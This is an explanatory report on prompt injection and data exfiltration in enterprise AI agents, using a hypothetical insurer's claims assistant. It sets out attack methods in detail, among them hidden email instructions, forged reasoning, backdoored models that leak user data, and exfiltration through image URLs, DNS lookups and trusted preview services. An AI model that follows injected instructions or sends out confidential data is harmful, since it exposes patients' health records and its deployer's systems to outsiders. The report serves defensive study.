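# Security flaws in enterprise AI agents as model risk and regulatory risk

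## How an AI agent is connected to company data

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools, with limited or no human approval. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a given text. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as searching files, querying a database or opening a web address. Companies use agents because much office work consists of looking something up in several places and then doing something small with the result, and an agent can do both without a person copying text between windows.

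An AI agent needs access to company data to be useful. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), lists email accounts, meeting notes, internal discussions and customer databases as examples of what organisations commonly open to their agents. Outsiders write some of that material. If one of them puts instructions into an email, the agent may follow them and use its tools to send confidential data to the sender. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. Whether the result is a failure of the model, a breach of law or both depends a good deal on how the company has connected the agent to its data and tools.

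A hypothetical publicly traded health insurer has customers in the EU and the US. Its claims department uses an AI assistant that reads incoming email and customer files and can open web addresses. The insurer bought the assistant from a software company, which sends each request to a language model that another company trained and hosts.

### One request, step by step

A claims handler signs in and asks the AI agent whether Ms Keller has sent the invoice for her physiotherapy in Zurich, and how much of it her policy covers in euros. So far, the only new text is the handler's question, and only the handler's permissions apply.

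The assistant's software then searches the handler's mailbox and the claims files for passages that look related to the question, and finds two emails from Keller, the invoice and a few paragraphs of her policy. The search runs on the handler's permissions, so it finds only what she could have opened herself. But Keller wrote the emails and the clinic wrote the invoice, and the assistant may read both before anyone at the insurer does. Microsoft calls this step "grounding" in its documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely sold assistant of this type, and notes that the prompt can then include text from files and other content that Copilot finds.

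Next the software combines everything into one prompt, the text that the model will read. The prompt contains the vendor's standing instructions, any settings the insurer added, descriptions of the available tools, the handler's question and the retrieved passages. Labels may mark where an email begins and ends. But the access controls apply only during the search, so they don't limit what a sentence from the clinic can cause once it is in the prompt.

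The model now either answers or calls a tool. Here it calls a tool because it needs an exchange rate. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer guide to its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It produces a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, and ordinary software carries out the request. If the tool queries the customer database, the software uses the handler's credentials or those of a service account, which belongs to a program. Opening a public currency page requires no credentials, but it sends data outside the company, because whoever runs the website receives the address the model composed. AEPD describes calls to internet services as partial outputs of the agent, which may contain personal data and which the user may never see.

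The application then sends the result back to the model. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, it sends the tool definition, the original prompt, the model's tool call and the tool's output together. The model's input now includes text written by the owner of the currency website, along with the emails and the policy. The model can answer or request another tool. This cycle of request, execution and result, called the agent loop, repeats until the model answers.

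Finally, the vendor's software displays the answer, with the invoice date and the amount in euros, and typically stores the exchange in a history. The handler typed only one sentence of the text used to produce the answer. The rest came from the vendor, her employer, a customer, a clinic and a website owner, and the agent used her permissions for almost all the access it needed.

### Retrieval, connectors and memory

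Engineers call the search step retrieval, as in retrieval-augmented generation. The software usually cuts documents into chunks and stores a numerical representation of each chunk's meaning. For each question, it fetches the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. An email therefore gets into the prompt because it resembles the handler's question, regardless of who sent it.

A connector is software that links the agent to one store or service, such as the mail server or the claims database. Standard protocols such as the Model Context Protocol exist for this, and some products let ordinary employees combine connectors without programming. AEPD warns that this ease can lead staff to build agents outside the organisation's rules, because a working prototype hides how much is happening underneath. Our insurer may well have agents that its security team doesn't know about.

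Language models retain nothing from one request to the next, so products add memory as a separate component. Short-term memory holds the steps of the current task, while long-term memory carries facts about users, past cases and procedures from one session to another. AEPD contrasts a single pool, from which the agent picks whatever seems useful, with a memory that the organisation divides by purpose, case and user. With a single pool, details of Keller's treatment could appear while the handler works on somebody else's claim. Stored text can also carry an attacker's commands from an email into much later tasks.

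Logs are also a kind of memory. An investigator can use them to reconstruct what the agent did, but they contain the health data that the agent handled. When an outside company hosts the model, that company's logs may collect prompts from every business process that uses the model.

### Delegated permissions

An AI agent can act in a user's name, with access rights the user has delegated to it. Agents may also hold their own credentials for corporate accounts, and some products let the agent see the user's screen and move the cursor. Copilot uses delegated access, which is more usual. Microsoft limits it to data that the signed-in user may already open, so it has no general access to the organisation's data. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* describes a switch that lets the user shut off work data altogether.

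This stops a junior handler from reading the board's papers through the assistant. It does much less to limit the assistant to the data a task needs, because a person may open far more than that. Keller's question required two emails, one invoice and part of a policy. The handler's account gives access to her whole mailbox and, say, 40,000 customer files. She opens perhaps thirty of those files in a day, and might balk at a stranger's request to look through the rest. The assistant can search all of them in seconds.

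Under least privilege, a long-standing principle of security engineering, a program gets only the access its task requires. ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter on agents by the UK's data protection regulator, similarly says that organisations should not give an agent access to information merely because it might be useful one day. In practice, they often do. Adithyan RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, an opinion piece on the technology site VentureBeat, attributes this to developers who grant broad credentials because that is the fastest way to get a demonstration working.

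Haste is probably only part of the reason companies give agents broad access. Some of those the ICO consulted pointed out that agents with little access can do little, and that wider context helps them perform better. People buy an assistant like this so that they don't have to know where the answer is, but setting narrow permissions for each task requires someone to know in advance which files the task will involve. A company can compromise, for instance by having the agent ask before it opens certain personal data, but answering each request uses up some of the time the assistant was meant to save.

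### Who can see and change what

Three parties are involved in the insurer's assistant. The model developer trains the model, the product vendor sells the agent built on it, and the deploying organisation, here the insurer, runs the agent on its own data. One company can fill two of these roles, as when a developer sells its own assistant.

Only the model developer can retrain the model to respond differently to instructions in an email. If the developer also hosts the model, it receives the prompts but cannot see the insurer's permission settings. How much it can see of the tools depends on where they run. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the customer's application, from server tools such as web search. Where a tool runs can therefore determine whose records contain the web address the assistant opened to look up Ms Keller's exchange rate, and so who can later find out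 if it opened a different address instead.

The vendor controls the orchestrator, the program that assembles the prompt and runs the loop. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* explains that the orchestrator in Copilot Chat also coordinates safety checks and logs each interaction for audits. A vendor that hosts its product can fix it for every customer at once. Microsoft did so in 2025 with EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that let an outsider extract company data. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reported that customers did not need to do anything. They could hardly have fixed the flaw themselves, since the code runs on Microsoft's systems.

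The insurer controls the assistant's set-up. It can decide which data the assistant reaches and which actions it may take without approval, remove the web tool, or choose not to deploy the assistant at all. It has its own mail and database logs, plus whatever the vendor exposes, but it is doubtful that these are enough to establish what happened. RK observes that many teams don't record an agent's intermediate decisions in enough detail to say what it did and why. Yet under EU data protection law the insurer is normally the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data are used, and the vendor is its processor. The ICO, writing about the similar UK rules, acknowledges that developers and deployers lack full control over how agents behave, but still holds organisations responsible for the personal information they use.

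### Vulnerabilities, exploits and incidents

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. For example, text in an email might be able to make the insurer's assistant open an address the sender chose. An exploit is a working method for using the weakness, such as an email worded so that it reliably makes the assistant open that address. An incident is an event with actual effects, such as Keller's file reaching a stranger.

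Researchers often publish an exploit when no incident has occurred. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, states that a published proof of concept is a public exploit but is not evidence that the vulnerability has been exploited. Incidents also happen without an attacker, as when an agent mistakenly sends a customer's file to the wrong address.

Security teams refer to a published vulnerability by its CVE identifier, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* defines as a unique code for one specific vulnerability. EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711. The CVE Program, a voluntary international effort, authorises organisations to assign these codes. Many are vendors, and a vendor usually gets the first opportunity to assign a code for a flaw in its own product. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the use of AI in a product cannot be the sole basis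 for deciding whether a flaw gets a code, but other provisions leave many agent flaws without one. If the insurer had built its assistant in-house and never offered it to the public, flaws in it would normally get no code. Nor would an administrator's well-documented change to the default settings, even one that exposes far too much data. A trick that gets past an inherently imperfect filter normally doesn't count as a vulnerability unless the filter is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific defect. The insurer therefore learns little about its own deployment if it searches the CVE list and finds nothing under its vendor's name.

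Many CVE entries carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and scores of 9.0 or higher are critical. The base score reflects properties of the flaw itself: whether an attacker can reach it over a network, how difficult the attack is, whether the attacker needs an account or some action by the victim, and how badly the attack harms the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data.

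Severity scores depend on judgement, as those for EchoLeak show. In the entry that GCVE reproduces, Microsoft scores the flaw 9.3 (critical) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) scores it 7.5 (high). They agree that the attack works remotely, is easy, needs neither an account nor a click, and seriously damages confidentiality. Microsoft also judged that the effects spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data, but NIST disagreed on both points. The US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation as "none" in June 2025.

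NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". EchoLeak, for example, has the same base score whether a firm's Copilot reads canteen menus or medical invoices. CVSS includes optional metrics for an organisation's own circumstances, but the organisation has to fill them in. Independent scores are also becoming rarer. NIST (2026) reported that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and since April 15, 2026 it no longer routinely adds its own score where the assigner has supplied one. For a new flaw of this kind, the insurer may have only the vendor's score.

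### One flaw, several failures

If a stranger's email gets the claims assistant to send out Keller's file, the failure lies partly in the model, because it treated a sentence in the email as something to act on. A model that reliably declined to do so would not have sent the file. RK argues that the model is rarely the weak point, and that the risks he lists would survive a switch to a better-aligned model because they come from the workflow around it. This seems right for excessive permissions and missing logs, but it goes too far for prompt injection, which is also on his list. EchoLeak fits his argument badly too because, as TechRepublic described it, the attack got around Copilot's strict permissions by manipulating how Copilot interpreted what it read.

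One can call the leak a fault of the model, because it acted against its user's intentions. One can equally call it a fault of the system, because somebody chose to give the same loop access to private records, a stranger's text and a way to send data out. Either way, it may also be a legal failure, because health data went to a person with no right to them. Retraining is up to the model developer, while the vendor and the insurer control the loop and its permissions. A regulator will probably write first to the insurer, which can't change the model. When does the same flaw count as each of these failures, and what does each company owe when it counts as more than one?

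## Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places their own instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model acts on them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the application and types the instructions in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in an email, web page or file that the application reads while working for someone else, who becomes the victim. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that one poisoned page can compromise every user whose application retrieves it, with no further effort from the attacker.

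A claims handler who coaxes an insurer's assistant into revealing its vendor's standing instructions is using direct prompt injection. An indirect injection could start with a stranger's email that includes a paragraph telling the assistant to find a customer's file and send it out. The paragraph may be in white text on a white background, and attackers can also put instructions into images or audio. If a handler later asks about something else and the assistant's search retrieves the email, the paragraph enters the prompt along with her question. The attack requires no account at the insurer and no unusual action by the handler. EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, was an indirect injection.

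OpenAI has demonstrated indirect prompt injection on the agent in its own browser, Atlas. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

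The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. The targets then were mostly chatbots, and the attackers were the people chatting with them. In 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues first described the indirect form in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They showed it working against Microsoft's Bing Chat and test applications they had built on GPT-4, and warned that attackers could use it to steal data.

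Definitions of prompt injection still vary. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack as the work of a third party, neither the user nor the AI, which excludes the direct form. Yet OpenAI also publishes results for "direct prompt injection", so a figure for a model's resistance to prompt injection may not cover indirect attacks, such as instructions in a stranger's email. For the insurer, the indirect form is more serious, because a handler can already open most of the files she might trick the assistant into showing her.

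### Related attacks and failures

Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a drug. The attacker is usually the user. Jailbreaking overlaps with prompt injection, since an injected email may itself contain a jailbreak, but Brodt and colleagues treat them as separate steps: injection delivers the text to the model, and jailbreaking overcomes the model's refusal. Attacks on an office assistant can often succeed without a jailbreak. The claims assistant routinely looks up customers and opens web addresses, so training it to refuse harmful requests does little good when a malicious request looks like normal work.

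In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from, so the model is already damaged when the insurer starts using it. Prompt injection does not change the model. If the insurer deletes the malicious email, the next request is unaffected unless the agent has copied the instructions into its long-term memory. "Poisoning" can also refer to planting documents in a document store. A planted document that only gives a false reimbursement rate is not prompt injection, because it contains no instructions, and it would mislead a human handler just as well.

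Misalignment is a mismatch between what a model tends to do and what its developer intended, and it can occur without an outsider's involvement. A misaligned assistant might leak Ms Keller's file even if every email in its inbox is harmless. An assistant that leaks the file because of instructions injected through an email is serving the sender's goal, and its only troubling tendency may be a readiness to follow instructions.

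SQL injection looks like the closest relative of prompt injection. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and make the database run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command independently of the text, so it only stores or compares the text, even if the text is a valid SQL command.

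A language model has no separate place for commands. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the centre, calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because many security professionals assume that a similar fix will work for prompt injection. He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, security engineers' term for a privileged program that a less privileged user tricks into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises organisations to manage prompt injection as a risk that will remain, and to consider not using a language model where they cannot tolerate that risk.

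SQL injection usually reaches one database, whereas prompt injection reaches whatever the agent's tools reach. Brodt and colleagues add that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, does not have deterministic results. The same email may fail one day and work the next, so an insurer learns very little from a single failed attack.

### How a model tells who is speaking

The claims assistant's model receives the combined prompt as a single sequence of tokens. Developers divide the sequence with tags that give each stretch of text a role, such as system for the vendor's instructions, user for the handler's question, and tool for retrieved content. Models that reason before answering have another role for their working notes. Developers train the model to give system text priority over user text and to treat tool text as information rather than instructions.

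An application can prevent outsiders from inserting genuine tags, but the tags don't restrict the model the way file permissions restrict the search. A sentence in the email can affect the next token in the same way as a sentence from the handler. If the model gives the email less authority, that is only because training made it likely to.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined what models learn from this training. They built probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate which role the model assigns to each token. They trained the probes on ordinary web text, wrapping identical passages in the tags for five different roles. Because the words were the same each time, the probes could only learn how the tags affected that activity.

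The researchers then ran a probe on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, the probe gave the model's working notes an average probability of 85% of being its own reasoning. The average was 83% with all the tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags, which should have made the notes register as user text. The model apparently uses the same internal feature for text that has a role's tag and text that merely sounds like that role, and the style has more effect when the two conflict. Across 200 real conversations and four models, text in the style of a user still registered mostly as user text inside tool tags, with averages between 76% and 88%. An agent is in much the same position when it reads an email containing a command, because the email is tool output but the command can sound like the user.

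To test whether this confusion matters for attacks, Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise web pages, each containing a hidden command to upload a confidential file. They wrapped the same command in 212 different framings, some of which claimed that it came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, they compared the agent's behaviour with a score for how strongly the command registered as user text before the agent produced its first token. The attack succeeded 2% of the time where the score was lowest and 70% where it was highest. A plain claim that the command came from the user was often enough to raise the score, and among the framings that made this claim, higher scores still went with more success.

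Imitating the model's own reasoning worked even better than imitating the user. In a separate test, a hidden command alone succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on most models, and in 26% on the weakest. When the researchers added forged reasoning that justified the upload, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. In chat tests, absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. But when the researchers rewrote the forged reasoning in a different style and kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The attack seems to have depended on the style of the reasoning rather than its content.

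The 70% in the web page experiment describes the attempts that confused the model most, so it isn't a forecast for a real attack. A framing might also make an agent comply in some way the probes don't measure, though the link held when the researchers controlled for the role each framing claimed. They probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and much stronger ones are now in use. Still, the study offers a measurable reason why the same command fails in one wrapper and works in another, which counts of successful attacks can't provide.

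It also suggests two ways a model could resist an injected email. The model could detect that the text came from outside and ignore any commands in it, however they are worded, or it could recognise a familiar kind of attack. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models mostly do the latter, which leaves them exposed to unfamiliar attacks. This defence has a drawback even when it works, because a model that has learned to avoid uploads in general will also be less likely to make one when the handler asks.

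### Can anyone eliminate it?

The case that nobody can fully remove prompt injection from current models has three premises:

1. **One channel.** Instructions and data reach the model as one sequence of tokens.
2. **Learned separation.** The model tells them apart only through tendencies acquired in training, and such tendencies fail on some inputs.
3. **An adaptive attacker.** Attackers can search for those inputs, and search again after each fix.

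If all three hold, every current model will follow some injected instruction that a determined attacker can find.

There is good reason to doubt that safe SQL queries have a complete equivalent for an agent with open-ended work. A database can treat a visitor's text as inert because it never needs to interpret it, whereas the claims assistant has to interpret Keller's email, including what she wants, and let that influence what it does next. Tags arguably provide a second channel already, and developers could strengthen it. Some researchers have tried adding the role to the numerical representation of each token, so that the label accompanies every word of an email, but the model would still have to learn how to use the label. Somebody may yet invent an equivalent for language models, since programmers wrote vulnerable SQL for years before safe queries became the norm.

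Training has improved learned separation more than the role-confusion study might suggest. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that the company trained against a range of defending models and then used to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. Attacks with forged reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, with no loss of ordinary abilities. OpenAI's October 2026 system card for GPT-6 continues the trend. According to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on tests of indirect injection.

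These results strongly suggest that training has some lasting effect. They don't refute the premise, which requires only that some attacks succeed, and a stranger can send the insurer a hundred emails for almost nothing. It also remains unclear whether GPT-5.6 learned to track where text comes from or learned to recognize a very large number of attacks. The probes that Ye and colleagues built could help settle this, but they require access to a model's internal activity, which OpenAI does not give outsiders.

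Security research often considers attackers who adapt to defenses. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which human testers achieved success rates of up to 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. A stranger who writes to the insurer is in a weaker position than those testers because he can't watch the assistant work. David C also notes that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and failed tool calls may expose him in the process. Defenders adapt too, and OpenAI's in-house attacker learns from the target agent's reasoning, which outsiders never see.

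However, an attacker can practise on a copy of the agent first. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI-run vending machine in its office and a simulated copy of the agent to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. Someone who wants the insurer's files could buy the same assistant, load it with invented customer records and test malicious emails on it until one works.

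Nobody can currently guarantee that a given model will resist every malicious email, though developers can make successful attacks rare. A successful injection does not have to cause a leak, because the software around the model can restrict which actions untrusted text can trigger.

Those who build and study these systems mostly accept that prompt injection has not been solved. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees difficult. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, still called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

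OpenAI likens prompt injection to online scams, which also persist. The Decoder, a technology news site, objects that this comparison shifts responsibility onto users, because companies can teach people to spot scams but only OpenAI can find a technical fix for its models. The objection applies to the insurer, since training every handler to spot suspicious emails would not change how the assistant reads its mail. The comparison is more useful as advice on design. Companies have long limited the refunds that a single deceived clerk can pay out, and they can limit what an agent may do in the same way.

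### Hard cases

Suppose Keller emails the insurer and asks it to send her treatment plan to a new physiotherapist. Her email contains an instruction, but she isn't the assistant's user. If the assistant sends the plan without consulting anyone, it has treated retrieved text as a command, just as it would in an attack, even though Keller isn't attacking anyone. If her estranged husband sent the same sentence with a different address, it would be an attack, but the wording would not distinguish it from Keller's request.

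OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a real attack email that reads like ordinary office correspondence about a restructuring. It worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests in 2025. OpenAI argues that recognising such an email is as difficult for a filter as recognising a lie, and that the filter often lacks the necessary context. The insurer has some of that context, because it knows Keller's address and who may receive her records.

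A workable definition must therefore include authority as well as the origin of the text. An email is an injection if its author is trying to make the agent do something that neither its user nor the deploying organisation has authorised. Keller's email doesn't meet this definition, and an assistant that acts on it too readily has made its own mistake about what it is permitted to do. Ignoring every request in an email wouldn't solve the problem, because some requests are legitimate, such as an invoice's request for payment. Models can also be too cautious, and 鲍 reports OpenAI's observation that its models sometimes mistake obstacles in a test for prompt injections.

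An agent can also leak data without any injected text. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built such agents and called the attack Back-Reveal. The attacker takes a model that anyone can download, trains a hidden rule, called a backdoor, into its weights, and offers it online as a specialist assistant. When a user's question contains certain ordinary words from the specialist field, the agent retrieves its stored data about the user and sends it to the attacker, disguised as a search request.

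In tests on three models, using invented user data, the backdoor worked on more than 94% of the questions meant to trigger it. With triggers of two or more words, it activated on at most 0.3% of ordinary questions. The models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%, so a company that tried one out would have noticed little. Two widely available prompt injection filters did not prevent the leak, because they inspected incoming text and the stolen data was in the outgoing request.

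This is not prompt injection by the definition above, because the user's question is innocent and nobody has planted an instruction in what the agent reads. The classification is less clear later in the conversation, when the attacker's server returns text that steers the agent towards drawing out more personal details. The attack works only if the victim downloads the tampered model. The insurer's vendor uses a model that its developer hosts, so the insurer is not exposed to this attack, but it would be if the vendor switched to a free specialist model from an unknown source.

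*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) distinguishes between backdoors in a model's weights, instructions planted in memory, tampered plugins and injection at the moment of use. All of these can leave the same record of tool calls, but they need different evidence and remedies. If Keller's file leaves the insurer and an investigator finds an email with hidden instructions, deleting the email may be enough, provided the agent has kept no copy in memory. If the inbox is clean, the investigator has to find out where the plugins and the model came from, and the insurer may have to ask its vendor.

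## How injected instructions take data out

Exfiltration is the transfer of confidential data to someone not entitled to it. An agent can do this by opening a web address, without sending anything that looks like a message. The address can hold plenty of text after the website's name, and whoever runs the website can read the full address of each request in the server's log. If a stranger's email gets the claims assistant to add Ms Keller's diagnosis to an address on his website and open it, he has the diagnosis as soon as the request arrives, even if no page exists at that address.

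### The three conditions

An outsider can steal data through an agent this way only if the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), a post about a security report of the same title, he applied the idea to EchoLeak and noted that a dozen other products had already suffered similar attacks. The insurer's assistant meets all three conditions because it reads customer files, reads email from anyone and can open web addresses.

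Removing any one of these three conditions stops the theft. Without access to the customer files and the mailbox, the assistant could still follow the stranger's instruction and open his website, but it would have no confidential data to put in the web address. If it read only text written by the insurer's own staff, the stranger couldn't give it an instruction. If it couldn't send anything outside the company, it might still copy Keller's diagnosis into a web address, but the address would stay on the handler's screen.

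Each condition is harder to remove than it looks. An assistant that can't open customer files still has private data if it searches the mailbox, because Keller's emails describe her treatment. Files that look internal often contain text written by outsiders, such as the clinic's invoice. The way out may be a display feature that nobody thinks of as a tool. When researchers found EchoLeak, Copilot could not send emails on its own (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*), but data could still leave through the pictures in its answers. The way out can be any place where the agent can write and the attacker can read, and it need not involve the web. For example, if the assistant can write notes that appear in the insurer's customer portal, a dishonest policyholder can read them there.

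Willison's claim concerns injected instructions, and data can leak without them. The backdoored agents that Zhang and Pei built needed no untrusted content to start leaking, because the attacker had trained the instruction into the model. An agent that meets all three conditions also may not leak, because the malicious text has to reach the prompt, the model has to follow it, and the data has to get past any filters. The insurer can use the conditions to judge whether theft by injection is possible before anyone has measured how likely it is.

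### Harm without a way out

Suppose the insurer removes the web tool and blocks links and images, but lets the assistant update customer files. A stranger could send an email instructing the assistant to change the bank account on Keller's file. If the assistant complied, no confidential data would leave the company, but the next reimbursement would go to the stranger. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) mentions database writes and configuration changes among the harmful side effects that an agent's visible answer may not reveal. OpenAI's automated attacker also did harm without stealing anything when it got an agent to send a resignation letter.

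An agent with no write access can still mislead its user, for example by telling the handler that Keller's policy excludes physiotherapy. An agent that can post messages can also mislead other people. 三村 (2026) reports in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that attackers could make agents on Salesforce's Agentforce platform post phishing messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. Employees have more reason to trust such a message than an email from a stranger because it comes from their own company's software.

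Write access can restore the outbound route that the insurer removed. If an email with injected instructions gets the assistant to replace Keller's contact details, the insurer will send her next treatment statement to the attacker in its ordinary correspondence. This could happen weeks later, with no suspicious web request in the logs. Willison's conditions are therefore a good test for theft through an agent that only reads, but if the agent can change records, the insurer also has to ask what an outsider could gain from each change.

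### The confused deputy

The stranger cannot open Keller's file himself, so he has to get the claims assistant, which has access, to open it for him. This is why David C compares language models to a confused deputy, a program that an outsider can trick into using its authority on his behalf.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, compares the language model to a type of Unix program that runs with its owner's permissions, whoever starts it. Such a program lets ordinary users change their passwords, even though only the administrator may write to the password file. This is safe as long as the program does only that job. If a flaw lets users choose what the program writes, they gain the administrator's power over the file. The assistant has a much broader job, and outsiders can influence how it does that job by writing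 to it.

Ordinary access controls don't catch this. They establish that the handler may open Keller's file, but not whose idea the request was.

Lan and colleagues distinguish agents from older cases, in which the deputy is confused about whom it is serving. An agent is instead confused about what its user intended. The assistant knows that it works for the handler but can't reliably tell whether opening a web address is part of what she wants. The traditional description also seems to fit, because Ye and colleagues found that a command inside a tool's output can register in the model as the user's own words, which is confusion about who is speaking.

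Aim Labs, the research group that found EchoLeak, proposed a narrower term, "LLM scope violation" (LLM stands for large language model). Ravia, who heads the group, uses it for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make the model draw on trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He hopes that a specific name will lead to a specific defence, as happened with buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Once engineers had singled out the overflows that affect a region of memory called the stack, they could design a safeguard against them, the stack canary.

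The email in Aim Labs' demonstration read like instructions to an employee, so a filter that looked for suspicious wording had little to detect. But its instructions called for information from outside the email, which Ravia considers the main warning sign. This is a better clue than the wording because an attacker can't steal anything without making the model use information from outside the email.

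Honest emails can also require the assistant to read privileged data. Keller might ask how much of her physiotherapy allowance is left, and the assistant can't answer without looking at her policy. Ravia writes that an email from outside the organisation should not be able to relate to the organisation's privileged data. A claims assistant that followed this rule strictly would be useless. Looking up Keller's allowance leaks data only if the result goes to someone other than Keller or the insurer's staff, so a workable rule would also have to consider where the data goes. The term also leaves out some injections, such as an email that supplies a new bank account number and asks the assistant to enter it.

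### Routes out

The simplest method uses a link. The injected instructions direct the model to include a link in its answer, with the confidential data in the link's address. The data leaves when the user clicks the link, so vendors often remove links to unknown websites from an agent's answers.

An image can send the data without a click. Chat windows usually display formatted text, including images, and the browser requests each image from its address as soon as the answer appears. If that address is on the attacker's server and contains Keller's diagnosis, displaying the answer sends the diagnosis to the attacker. Zenity's *Zero Click Attacks When TTPs Resurface Across Platforms* reports that Johann Rehberger demonstrated the technique against a Bing agent on June 18, 2023, and that it still worked more than two years later.

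Data can also leave through domain-name lookups, a less familiar route. Before a computer can contact a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The lookup normally reaches a server that the domain's owner runs or rents. An attacker who owns a domain can have the agent look up a name that begins with stolen data and ends with that domain. The lookup delivers the data even if a firewall blocks the connection that would have followed. A name can hold only a little text, but that is enough for a password or a policy number.

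An attacker can also take data out through a service the company trusts. Many products allow connections only to a list of approved domains, but some services on those domains fetch other addresses, for example to show a preview. The browser contacts the approved service, which then requests an address on the attacker's server that contains the data. Making a server send requests on an outsider's behalf is an old attack called server-side request forgery. The trusted service becomes a second confused deputy, because the attacker is using its place on the approved list.

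Finally, the agent may have a tool that sends data out directly, by opening a web address, sending an email or running code. The insurer's assistant has such a tool by design, since it needs one to look up exchange rates. The tool can run without anything appearing in the chat window. Removing the web tool closes this route, but data can still get out if the company continues to display pictures.

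### Leaks that the answer doesn't show

Many tests of prompt injection judge an attack by what the model writes to the user. Lan and colleagues, four researchers at eBay, instead counted the requests that reached an attacker's server. "Egress" in their title means outgoing network traffic.

The researchers' agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model that anyone can download, and had a secret in its context, such as a key that gives a program access to a service. The user always asked it to summarise a web page. The agent's software automatically fetched a preview of the page, and the preview contained an instruction to send the secret in a web request. In their example, the instruction was presented as a routine connection check.

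They call this implicit prompt injection, because the instruction arrives through an automatic step that the user neither requests nor sees. The instruction can be in a page's title or description, as well as in its visible text. If the claims assistant previewed every link in an incoming email, the sender could put instructions on the linked page and keep the email itself harmless.

The researchers put the instruction in one of four parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through a chain of redirects, and asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. Data reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server, so the injection caused the requests.

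Redirects made almost no difference to how often the attack worked, but splitting the secret into pieces lowered the success rate, since the agent had to follow more complicated instructions. The results for the individual combinations imply that the attack worked in 238 of 240 runs when it asked for the whole secret and in 185 of 240 when it asked for pieces.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the user saw only a harmless answer. The model had put the secret into a tool call and then written its reply as usual. Because the tool call and the reply are separate outputs, a check on the reply alone would have missed about 400 of the 423 leaks.

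Splitting the secret also made it harder to spot in outgoing traffic. Companies use data loss prevention software to search that traffic for confidential material, and the software often inspects one request at a time. Sensitive data appeared in the first request in 97% of runs when the agent was told to send the whole secret, and in 26% when it was told to send pieces. A four-character fragment can pass for the technical data that programs routinely send. The attacker can reassemble the pieces on his own server, but splitting the secret makes the attack less likely to succeed.

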